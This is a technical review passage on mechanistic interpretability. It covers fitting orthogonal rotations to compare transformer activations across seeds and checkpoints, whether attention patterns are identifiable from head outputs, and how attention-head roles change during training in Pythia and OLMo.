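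The choice of alignment method can itself make neuron order look unstable. Sharma and colleagues also ran weight matching separately at each checkpoint, and it failed until about epoch 80, even though P worked at nearly every epoch. They attribute the failure to the algorithm's reliance on large weights, which appear later in training. A researcher who saw only these separate matches might have concluded that the neurons settled into a fixed order around epoch 80, when that order already existed. None of these experiments includes a language model, but they all suggest that wholesale reordering is rare once training is under way.

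### Fitting a rotation

Permutations can't describe a gradual turn of the residual stream, and researchers who want to measure one usually fit an orthogonal matrix instead. Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but cannot stretch them. The method, called orthogonal Procrustes, starts with activations from two networks or checkpoints on the same tokens:

1. Stack the n vectors from one checkpoint as the rows of X and the n vectors from the other as the rows of Y, with the same token in the same row, and subtract the average row from each.
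2. Compute the d-by-d matrix C = YᵀX, where d is the width of the residual stream.
3. Factor C by singular value decomposition, C = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S holds the singular values.
4. Set R = UVᵀ.

This R brings YR as close to X as any orthogonal matrix can. The squared distance between them is

‖YR − X‖² = ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RᵀC)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, and its trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, which R = UVᵀ attains.

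For example, four tokens might have the vectors (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at one checkpoint and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) at a later one. Each token's two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. The fit gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates the later vectors exactly onto the earlier ones, so the arrangement of the tokens hasn't changed.

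The size of the rotation is its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector alone:

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R)

A random rotation in many dimensions has a trace close to zero, so its Frobenius distance from the identity matrix is about √(2d), or 32.0 for Pythia-70m, where d is 512.

### How different are the coordinates between seeds?

McCann used this method to test whether a description of one model's activations would work on another model. The descriptions came from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each direction, or feature, is present, and a decoder adds the directions back together. Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is. It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average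 activation, and negative if it is worse.

McCann trained autoencoders on the toy transformer described earlier, which tracks nested brackets, and on nine Pythia-70m models with different seeds. He then applied the autoencoders to other seeds and checkpoints, with and without a fitted rotation.

| Comparison | Explained variance without rotation | With rotation | ‖R − I‖ | Value for a random rotation |
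|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, between seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 | 32.00 |
| Toy model, between independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m seed 1, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.00 |
| Toy model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.31 |

The ranges cover different positions in the network and, for the toy seeds, different pairs of models. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle. For the matrices fitted between Pythia seeds, the angles of these eigenvalues also matched those of orthogonal matrices drawn uniformly at random, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) of 0.0027. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random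 rotation.

The coordinates don't carry over from one seed to another, but there is less support for the claim that the models are otherwise the same than the explained variance suggests. McCann also fed the toy autoencoder Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contained no information about any particular token, yet explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation can therefore mean that the two sets of activations have the same overall shape, without showing that a given feature represents the same thing in both models.

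Feature firing is a better test, because it compares the models token by token. McCann measured how strongly each feature fired in two Pythia seeds and correlated the results. Before rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the position in the network. After rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. Rotation clearly recovers some shared structure, but a correlation of 0.44 corresponds to only about 19% shared variance. That is hard to reconcile with McCann's view that rotation accounts for most of the difference and leaves "a small residual".

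Evidence that the models share features has to come from how well the rotated activations match, not from R being orthogonal or looking random. Step 4 returns an orthogonal matrix for any data, and R would also look random if the two models had nothing in common except a similar spread of activations. A useful control would be a rotation that aligns only the directions of greatest variance, without pairing tokens. If this rotation recovered explained variance just as well, the recovery would be weak evidence of shared features.

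Another of McCann's results seems to conflict with a random rotation. For each feature in one Pythia seed, he looked for the most similar decoder direction in another seed, in the original coordinates, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should have reduced this to about 0.16, the expected best match for a random direction among 4,096 others in 512 dimensions. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders align while the encoders are rotated, but a rotation of the stream would rotate both. The high similarity may instead arise because the autoencoders started from the same random values and many decoder directions barely moved during training. Comparing autoencoders with different starting values would test this.

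McCann also tried to align the toy models' weights. After he allowed for reordering, rescaling and rotation, the largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix was between 0.26 and 0.30, far above his threshold of 0.001 for a match. The models shared frozen input and output weights, which should have made alignment easier. The effects of removing a component from one model and its counterpart from another were also only moderately correlated, at 0.52 to 0.69. McCann reads this as a real difference in the weights, although his search, like the matching algorithms, can't rule out a better alignment.

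### Do coordinates rotate within one run?

The comparison between steps 3,000 and 143,000 is the most relevant to drift. In layer 3 of one Pythia-70m run, an autoencoder's explained variance was 0.91 at its own checkpoint, −0.86 at the other, and 0.73 at the other after rotation. Rotation recovered about 90% of the drop, but the unexplained variance was still about three times as high as it had been originally (27% versus 9%), so something besides the stream's orientation had also changed.

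This is unsurprising, because the model had seen only about 6 billion of its 300 billion training tokens by step 3,000. The two checkpoints compute different functions, so the experiment shows only that coordinates rotated while the model was learning. Mere relabelling would require them to rotate while the function stayed the same, which the experiment doesn't show.

The distance of 16.81 is about half the value for a random rotation, but rotations this close to the identity occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible rotations. In 512 dimensions, almost every random rotation is very close to 32 from the identity, and 80% of the rotations between seeds had distances between 31.94 and 32.03. McCann's conclusion that drift within a run covers about half of the space therefore confuses distance with volume. From the formula for ‖R − I‖, the trace of R is about 371, so the average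 coordinate axis has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with its earlier direction, compared with near zero for unrelated coordinates. Over nearly the whole run, then, the model kept much of its original orientation, unlike models from different seeds.

The toy model shows that even 16.81 may overstate the movement. At its input, the distance between checkpoints was 10.4, close to the random value of 11.31, yet the autoencoder still had an explained variance of at least 0.90 without any rotation. The distance is more likely to be large because the data left most of R undetermined than because drift was concentrated at the input, which is McCann's explanation. The model has nine meaningful tokens and six position signals, so its input vectors span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. In the other 49, no data constrain the Procrustes fit, and the singular value decomposition fills in arbitrary directions.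 If the 15 dimensions in use hadn't moved and the other 49 were random, the distance would be about √98, or 9.9.

A researcher can check for this by fitting R separately on two halves of the tokens and comparing the results. McCann reports no such control, and a study of gradients shows how much it can matter. In *No Subspace to Track*, Thomas (2026) examined GaLore, a method that saves memory during training by keeping only the main directions of each gradient and recomputing them at intervals. In Pythia-160m, the subspace of 128 main directions seemed to rotate by 0.742 of the maximum possible distance from one computation to the next. But when Thomas computed the subspace twice at the same step, from two halves of one batch, the results differed by 0.725 of the maximum. Nearly all the apparent rotation was therefore sampling noise, and only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible.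 Gradients are much noisier than activations, so McCann's figure might not shrink as much.

A change in the average activation could also contribute to the score of −0.86. If the average moved by 1.3 times the typical spread of the activations, and the autoencoder missed the whole shift, that alone would lower the score from 0.91 to −0.86. The Procrustes fit uses centred activations, so some of the recovery might come from removing such a shift. Recentring the activations without rotating them would separate the effect of the shift from that of the rotation.

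In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a LessWrong post about the preprint, McCann calls this comparison "the most dubious part of the experiment", since it covers one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints, and says that it shouldn't be taken seriously without further study. He also asks readers to scrutinise the claim that the rotations between seeds are uniformly random. He predicts that a fuller study would find a monotonic curve (one that never reverses direction), with less rotation nearer the output. The preprint has a single author and covers no model larger than 70 million parameters, but he has released the code, and the whole analysis runs in hours on one consumer graphics card. Repeating it at many of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take little compute.

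### Comparing weight matrices across checkpoints

Researchers who follow training through weights often compare a matrix such as W_Q with its earlier values. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and examined its query, key, value and output layers at different stages. But they dated the model's transitions by comparing the probabilities it gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, not from those layers, and concluded that its main structure was in place by around iteration 6,000 of 30,800. A fall in W_Q's similarity to its earlier values couldn't have supported that conclusion alone, because W_Q can change without changing where the head attends.

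Comparing several quantities for the same head narrows down the possible causes. The invariants from the previous section give the following patterns, for weights with the normalisation gains folded in:

| W_Q | QK product | Singular values of the QK product | Change that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Similar | Little change |
| Different | Similar | Similar | New coordinates inside the head |
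| Different | Different | Similar | Rotated residual stream, or attention to different content |
| Different | Different | Different | A change in how the head attends |

The third pattern is ambiguous, but fitting a rotation R that maps the later activations onto the earlier ones can help resolve it. The researcher can then replace the later QK product B with RᵀBR and compare again. If the products now match closely, rotation explains the change. If they don't, the head has probably started to respond to different content, provided that the tokens determine R well in the directions the head uses. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the comparison has to cover the QK products at several distances between tokens.

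High similarity is easier to interpret than low similarity. In Pythia-70m, each head's W_Q has 32,768 entries, and two unrelated matrices of that size usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero. A similarity of 0.9 between a head's W_Q at two checkpoints would therefore rule out any wholesale relabelling of that head's coordinates.

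## Can an attention pattern be recovered from what the head outputs?

The symmetries that make weights hard to compare can change the order of the heads but otherwise leave attention patterns unchanged, so the argument against interpreting those patterns is based on the head's output. If several patterns would have produced the same output, the output isn't enough to determine which one the head used.

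### More unknowns than equations

*On Identifiability in Transformers* makes this argument with linear algebra. For an input of d_s tokens, a head outputs H = AT, where A is the attention matrix and each row of T = VW_O is the vector the head would write if it attended only to the corresponding token. To recover A from H and T, we solve aT = h for each position, where a and h are that position's rows of A and H.

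1. Value vectors have length d_v, so T has rank at most d_v, however wide the residual stream is. The condition aT = h therefore supplies at most d_v independent equations.
2. The row a has d_s unknown entries. If d_s is larger than d_v, at least d_s − d_v independent directions ã satisfy ãT = 0. They span the left null space of T, and adding any of them to a leaves the output unchanged.
3. The new row must still sum to one, so the entries of ã must sum to zero. This adds one equation, which we can include by giving T an extra column of ones and requiring ã[T, 1] = 0. At least d_s − d_v − 1 directions survive, so there is at least one whenever d_s − d_v > 1.
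4. No entry of the new row may be negative. A softmax produces only positive numbers, so a has some room to move in every direction. The row a + λã is valid as long as λ is no larger than a_i/|ã_i| for every negative entry ã_i. This room can be tiny if the head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

For example, if three tokens have values 1, 2 and 3 (so d_s = 3 and d_v = 1), the pattern (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) outputs 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) outputs 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The two patterns differ by 0.2 × (1, −2, 1), and (1, −2, 1) is the only direction in which the weights can change without changing the output or their sum. Moving further in this direction brings the pattern close to (0.5, 0, 0.5), and moving the opposite way brings it close to (0, 1, 0). The head can therefore output 2 whether the middle token gets nearly all of the attention or almost none.

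Value vectors have length 64 in Pythia-160m and in BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions, so the theorem guarantees alternative attention patterns for their heads on inputs of 66 tokens or more. In a model that generates text from left to right, position i attends only to the first i tokens, so the count uses i instead of d_s.

The sentence about John and Mary has only about 15 tokens, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that its attention patterns are recoverable. But even a short input's patterns can be unrecoverable, because T can have a lower rank than its size allows. For example, Pythia's rotary embeddings put no information about position into the values, so in the first layer the two occurrences of "John" have identical rows in T, and the output doesn't show how a head divided its attention between them.

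### Could the head have produced the other pattern?

The theorem shows only that the pattern can't be inferred from the output, which is no reason to doubt a pattern recorded while the model runs. It also doesn't show whether the head could have produced any of the alternative patterns.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this omission matters. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of length d_k, so the score matrix has rank at most d_k. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the logarithms of the attention entries equal the scores up to a constant in each row. The head can therefore produce an alternative pattern only if the logarithms of its entries, after adding some constant to each row, form a matrix of rank at most d_k. To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews. For reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 random alternatives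 per review that satisfied the theorem's conditions. All the alternatives required full-rank scores, but the head's scores could have rank at most 64.

This experiment doesn't show that reachable alternatives are rare, because random sampling would miss them even if there were infinitely many. Counting free numbers shows why. Here is the count for 128 tokens, with keys and values of length 64:

- All patterns together have 128 × 127 = 16,256 free numbers. Matching the output uses up at most 128 × 64 = 8,192 of them, which leaves at least 8,064.
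- Patterns that come from scores of rank 64 have only 64 × (2 × 128 − 1 − 64) = 12,224 free numbers. Matching the output again uses up at most 8,192, which leaves at least 4,032.

So for almost every pattern that such a head can produce, a large continuous family of other reachable patterns gives the same output. The limit on rank only halves the guaranteed freedom to vary the pattern. A random alternative almost never falls in this family, just as a random point in a square almost never falls on a particular line.

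That count lets the queries and keys vary freely for a single input, but a real head must use the same W_Q and W_K on every input. In BERT-base, a head's QK product has 94,208 free numbers. If the values are known, each 128-token input supplies up to 8,192 equations, so a dozen inputs can supply more equations than there are unknowns. This doesn't prove that only one solution exists, but it is consistent with the theorem by Tran and colleagues that a layer's function almost always determines its QK products, which in turn determine every attention pattern. So the layer's outputs on enough texts may determine a head's pattern, even though the head's output on one long text does not.

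### Does the pattern explain the prediction?

The theorem was published during a debate over whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer that averaged the resulting vectors before classification. On one negative film review, the trained network attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another pattern that attended to "was" and gave the same prediction. They then searched systematically for the pattern most different from the original that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). In every dataset, they found very different patterns for many of the texts. Randomly shuffling the attention values also often made little difference to the prediction.

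Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction and the effect of deleting the word. Kendall's τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It rose to about 0.65 on both when they replaced the recurrent layer with one that processed each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent layer had already mixed the words together, so that attention to the position of "waste" was no longer attention to the word itself. Transformers also mix tokens, and the problem grows with depth.

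Part of their result follows from counting dimensions. A two-class classifier reduces the whole attention pattern to one number. The film reviews average 179 tokens, so the pattern for a review of that length can vary in 177 independent directions without changing that number or the pattern's sum. The exceptions included hospital notes describing a patient with diabetes, where a few words seem to have been decisive and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

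Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that alternative patterns exist but argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen each pattern separately and detached it from the parameters that compute attention, so nobody had shown that any model would produce those patterns. Bhardwaj and colleagues later found a similar gap in the theorem.

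To fill it, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a single model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while attending differently. It succeeded, though its patterns were less extreme than the ones chosen text by text. They then gave several sets of attention values to a simple network that saw each word in isolation and had to use those values as fixed weights. If the adversary's patterns were equally good accounts of which words mattered, they should have helped this network equally well. The scores are F1, for which 1 is perfect:

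| Source of the fixed weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original attention carried information about the words that was missing from the adversary's attention. On the fourth, anaemia, the adversary's attention did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter also fixed attention at equal values in the original architecture and found that performance on two news datasets fell by less than 0.01. Those two datasets therefore provide little evidence about attention, because learned attention barely improves performance there.

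Later papers disagree about how much the adversary proves. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model trained to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data and so end up with similar attention. If so, the adversary understates how different attention could be. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different attention. Choosing among many answers may constrain attention more than a yes-or-no label does. That could explain the failure on question answering, but not on sentence pairs, which usually have only three labels.

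Recent experiments on language models mostly change the attention and measure the effect, rather than test whether another pattern exists. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, seemed to get worse in the larger one, and changed in both directions in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that such tokens matter through the information in their hidden states and not through the attention they receive.

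That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but the null results come from distances of 40 to 90 tokens, and each Llama model had only two seeds. Pushing every head in the same direction is also a poor test of whether one head's attention to one token matters, which is the sort of claim that circuit researchers make.

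A more ordinary way to misread attention is to attribute a real pattern to the wrong cause. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) built a mechanism to steer a model's attention towards relevant concepts from a knowledge graph. With the mechanism on, the model gave relevant concepts 2.76 times as much attention as distractors, but the ratio was the same in a control experiment with it switched off. The mechanism also didn't change any of the model's answers.

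Attention can still be a useful rough guide to which tokens matter. Lan, Xu and colleagues (*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, 2025) score input tokens by how consistently they attract the most attention across layers. They report that these scores are about as faithful as those of more complex methods, but need 22% less memory and 30% less time. Such a score only requires attention to correlate with importance, which it can do even when the head's output doesn't determine its attention pattern.

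### Measuring what attention moves

If the trouble is that part of a pattern has no effect on the output, one remedy is to remove that part. *On Identifiability in Transformers* defines effective attention as the pattern minus its projection onto the left null space of T. With values t = (1, 2, 3), only the component along t remains:

(a·t / t·t) t = (2/14) × (1, 2, 3) ≈ (0.143, 0.286, 0.429)

Both patterns in the earlier example have this effective attention. It sums to 0.857 rather than one, and in other cases it can contain negative entries. It also gives the third token three times as much weight as the first, although both patterns gave them equal weight. In general, effective attention equals HT⁺, where T⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of T, so anyone who has the head's output and the values can compute it without seeing the pattern. It is unique because it leaves out everything that the output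 doesn't determine, including, in this example, whether the middle token received 60% of the attention or 20%.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* compares raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for inputs below 64 tokens, where the null space was empty, and their correlation fell as the inputs got longer. Raw attention to the [SEP] markers that separate passages of text in BERT's input peaks in the middle layers, and raw attention to punctuation peaks sharply in the last few layers. Both peaks disappear in effective attention. In one passage, removing the null component also revealed a link between "make" and a "them" 48 positions away, but the paper warns against reading much into a single example.

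*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar view of [SEP] by a simpler route. A head multiplies each token's vector f(x), which is that token's row of T, by the attention α that the token receives, so the paper measured the length of the product, ‖αf(x)‖. In BERT, the more attention a [SEP] marker received, the shorter its vector f(x) tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so heavy attention to [SEP] moved very little information. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although they received about as much attention.

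In a translation model, the method matched German words to English words more accurately than raw attention did. In the best layer, its alignment error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for raw attention. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. This comparison is useful evidence because people had marked the correct alignments independently of the model.

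*Which the Eye Fears* (2026) suggests how a token can have a large residual vector and still contribute little to the head's output. It finds that the coordinates with extreme values lie mostly in directions that have little or no effect on the value vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues' method works on inputs of any length, whereas effective attention can discount [SEP] in a short input only if the token vectors are linearly dependent. But their method doesn't make attention identifiable. The two patterns in the example have different weighted sizes, (0.2, 1.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4, 1.2), even though their outputs are equal.

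Both methods also depend on a choice that makes no difference to the model. BERT adds a learned bias to every value vector. Subtracting a constant from this bias subtracts the same constant from the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one, and the layer's output bias can add it back. For example, subtracting 2 changes the values (1, 2, 3) to (−1, 0, 1), but the layer still computes the same function. For the pattern (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the weighted sizes change from (0.2, 1.2, 0.6) to (0.2, 0, 0.2), so the middle token goes from contributing the most to contributing nothing. Effective attention becomes zero for every token.

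The claim that [SEP] contributes little therefore depends partly on where training happened to put the zero point. Earlier work that Kobayashi and colleagues cite also supports the claim, because it found that changing the amount of attention on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a projection that avoids this problem, though they chose it to make the result a probability distribution, which they consider easier to interpret. Their "efficient attention" removes only the null space of [T, 1], so it keeps the sum of the pattern as well as the output. Both patterns in the example become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and shifting the values by a constant does not change the result.

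They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but this is false. With the same values, the pattern (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The proof adds one token at a time and assumes the remaining weights still sum to one, which they generally don't.

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture and four of the text datasets, not on full transformers. Replacing attention with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged, as the algebra requires. They also report that original and adversarial patterns have nearly the same efficient attention when their predictions are close. The theory doesn't guarantee this similarity, because the adversary only has to match the final prediction, and many different attention-layer outputs can produce the same prediction.

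### Building heads whose attention is identifiable

Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer to change the architecture and suggest two ways to do it. One is to shorten the keys, which limits the patterns that a head can produce. Once the keys are half as long as the values, the count of free numbers above no longer guarantees alternative patterns, whatever the input length. Alternatives may still exist, so this makes attention more identifiable without proving it unique. The drawback is that the head has less choice about where to attend.

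The other way is to lengthen the value vectors until they have at least as many entries as the longest input has tokens. In their model, this meant going from 64 entries to 512 and adding the heads' outputs together instead of concatenating them as in the standard design. The value matrices become eight times as large. Even then, the token vectors stopped being linearly independent at about 380 tokens, probably because long texts contain many words with related meanings.

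They trained small classifiers with a single transformer layer to see whether accuracy suffered:

| Dataset | Standard, keys of length 64 | Standard, keys of length 1 | Long values, keys of length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.803 | 0.884 | 0.877 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.659 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.857 | 0.913 | 0.910 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.688 |

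Accuracy didn't fall, but these tasks are a weak test of whether shorter keys reduce it. A key of length 1 did better than a key of length 64 on all four, which suggests that the classifiers needed very little from attention. On sentence pairs, they also did worse than Jain and Wallace's recurrent network, which scored 0.78. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that harder tasks may need longer keys.

Neither design helps with existing models, such as the Pythia checkpoints, but a researcher can still test whether a change in a head's pattern would have affected the earlier head's output. Let A₁ and T₁ be the pattern and token vectors at the earlier checkpoint, and A₂ the pattern on the same text at the later one. If A₂T₁ is close to A₁T₁, the new pattern would have made almost no difference to that output. A move from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) in the three-token example would meet this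 condition, even though attention to the middle token had fallen by two thirds.

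## Do attention heads keep their roles as training continues?

A role such as "copies names" describes what a head does, so a head can keep that role when its weights change in ways that don't affect its behaviour. Whether it keeps the role as training continues depends partly on how researchers score the role and when they choose which heads to follow.

### How researchers score a role

Tigges and colleagues use a different test for each role, and some of the tests measure attention patterns. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came next. To test for this, they run the model on a repeated sequence and average how much each token attends to the one that followed its earlier copy.

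The test for name-mover heads uses the weights instead. It takes the residual stream at a name, just after the first layer of neurons, and applies the head's OV product, the final normalisation and the output matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The copy score is the proportion of names that appear among their own five highest-scoring tokens. Rotating the residual stream can't change this score, but the test assumes that the head attends fully to the name. It doesn't show whether the head does so in a real sentence, or which of two names it would copy.

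The test for copy suppression, in which a head lowers the probability of a word that has already appeared, measures the effect on the model's predictions:

score = 1 − D₁/D₂

D₂ is the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the head's output is replaced by an average. D₁ is the same divergence when only the head's copy suppression is kept. A score of 1 means copy suppression accounts for everything the head does.

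### Choosing heads late or afresh

The same run can look stable or unstable depending on when a researcher chooses the heads. Here are invented role scores for two heads:

| | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Someone who picks the best head at the start will follow A and report that the role disappeared, while someone who picks the best head at the end and traces it back will follow B and report that the role emerged late. Picking the best head again at each checkpoint gives scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which make it look as if little changed. These scores show whether any head had the role at each checkpoint, but finding out whether a particular head kept it requires following that head.

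Choosing the head with the highest score also exaggerates change. If Pythia-160m's 144 heads were equally good at a task and their scores differed only through independent noise, the highest-scoring head would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. If it were chosen at the final checkpoint, its earlier scores would usually be close to average, so it would seem to have improved when it hadn't. Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another removes the part of this error that comes from the prompts.

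### Circuits in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues chose afresh. They searched for a circuit at each checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- Indirect-object identification, the task with John and Mary (70 sentences).
- Choosing "he" or "she" for a named person (70 sentences).
- Completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (200 sentences).
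- Choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are" (200 sentences).

For each connection, the search estimates how much the loss would change if that connection carried its value from a corrupted sentence, such as one with the names swapped. It then looks for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's task performance when all the other connections carry corrupted values. The set can contain at most 5% of the model's connections.

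Once a model had started to learn a task, its performance rarely fell. The only marked decline was in the 70-million-parameter model, on subject-verb agreement. However, the measured behaviour of some heads weakened. Successor heads, which respond to "11" with "12" or to "Thursday" with "Friday", help with the task about years. They emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, and their combined score later declined, but the models still completed the years correctly.

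Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be performing the task, each with more influence on the output. Their measure would then fall, because it adds up the scores of the heads in the circuit without weighting them by influence. Another possible explanation is that the test doesn't match the task. Only the next item in a sequence counts in the test, whereas any later year is correct in the task. A head that came to favour all later numbers would lose its successor score while remaining useful.

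In Pythia-160m, the successor role also moved between heads. Head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head until late in training, when it lost this behaviour just as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. The heads are in different layers, so this wasn't a reordering of heads within a layer. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, where other parts of the model compensate when one part stops working, may have contributed, but they didn't test this.

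### Does the algorithm stay the same?

To find out whether the method changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered indirect-object identification at the end of training. They found three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in the larger models by duplicate-token heads, detect the repeated name.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) use this information to steer name-mover heads away from that name.
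3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers disrupted the identified heads and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct name. They divided that effect by the effect of disrupting every head that could influence the step. If the model had switched to another method, unidentified heads would have become more important and the ratio would have dropped. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. These ratios remained stable at every Pythia-160m checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of those checkpoints in larger models.

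This is good evidence for a stable algorithm, but only at a coarse level. Tigges and colleagues reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, so the ratios track roles rather than individual heads. Their criterion for the first step was also loose, because an influential head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average, although they also checked its attention patterns. Where the ratio is 50%, unidentified heads account for half the effect and could change what they do without changing the ratio.

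### Role switching in factual recall

*Time Course MechInterp* examines a larger model, OLMo-7B, on 160 facts such as Canada's capital being Ottawa. It covers 40 snapshots from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model at 2,731 billion. At each snapshot, it traces a prediction back through the network and keeps the heads and feed-forward layers (layers of neurons) whose contributions exceed a threshold. It then assigns each of the 1,024 heads to one category:

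- General heads contribute across all the words in the sentences.
- Entity heads contribute mainly to subjects and answers.
- Relation-specific heads contribute to answers for one kind of fact, such as capital cities.
- Fact-specific heads contribute to the answer for a single fact.
- Inactive heads have none of these roles.

The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 during training. This table gives the average rates of switching between consecutive snapshots, which are mostly about 21 billion tokens apart:

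| Role at one snapshot | Same role at the next | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | Relation-specific (4%) |
| Entity | 45% | General or relation-specific (21% each) |
| Relation-specific | 72% | General (11%) |
| Fact-specific | 48% | Inactive (29%) |
| Inactive | 96% | Fact-specific (3%) |

The high turnover among fact-specific heads is largely due to how they are defined. A head qualifies if it contributes to more than 10% of the tokens in one answer, and most answers are a few tokens long, so contributing to one token is enough. Suppose a relation has 17 facts with one-token answers. A head that contributes to one answer is fact-specific, but one that contributes to two is relation-specific, because 2/17 is above 10%. A small change in one contribution can therefore change the head's label. The study reports that reasonable changes to the threshold didn't alter the overall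 trends, but such changes wouldn't fix this problem.

The overlap between fact-specific heads at the last snapshot and in the final model was only 0.2, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The paper describes this snapshot as the one just before the final model, but nearly 70% of training came between them. If each set had 99 heads, as the final model's did, an overlap of 0.2 would mean 33 heads in common, compared with about 10 for two random sets of that size.

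The 32 feed-forward layers seemed steadier than the heads. Most were general throughout, and those that specialised usually became general again. However, many took on relation-specific roles at around 150 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy passed 80%. According to the study, the layers and heads should not be compared directly, because it used a threshold of 0.9 for feed-forward layers and 0.1 for heads, and because a whole layer of neurons is more likely to contribute to everything than one head is.

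### When attention and effect diverge

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, chose heads late in training and traced them back through earlier checkpoints. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily tend to rank the repeated name above the correct one in sentences like the one about John and Mary. At step 2,000, Pythia-160m ranked the correct name higher only 32% of the time, even though its loss on ordinary text was still falling.

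To find out how models recover, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in the final model with an average. They selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name, then measured that head at earlier checkpoints:

| Model | Step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
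| 160M | 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 160M | 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 160M | 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M | 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
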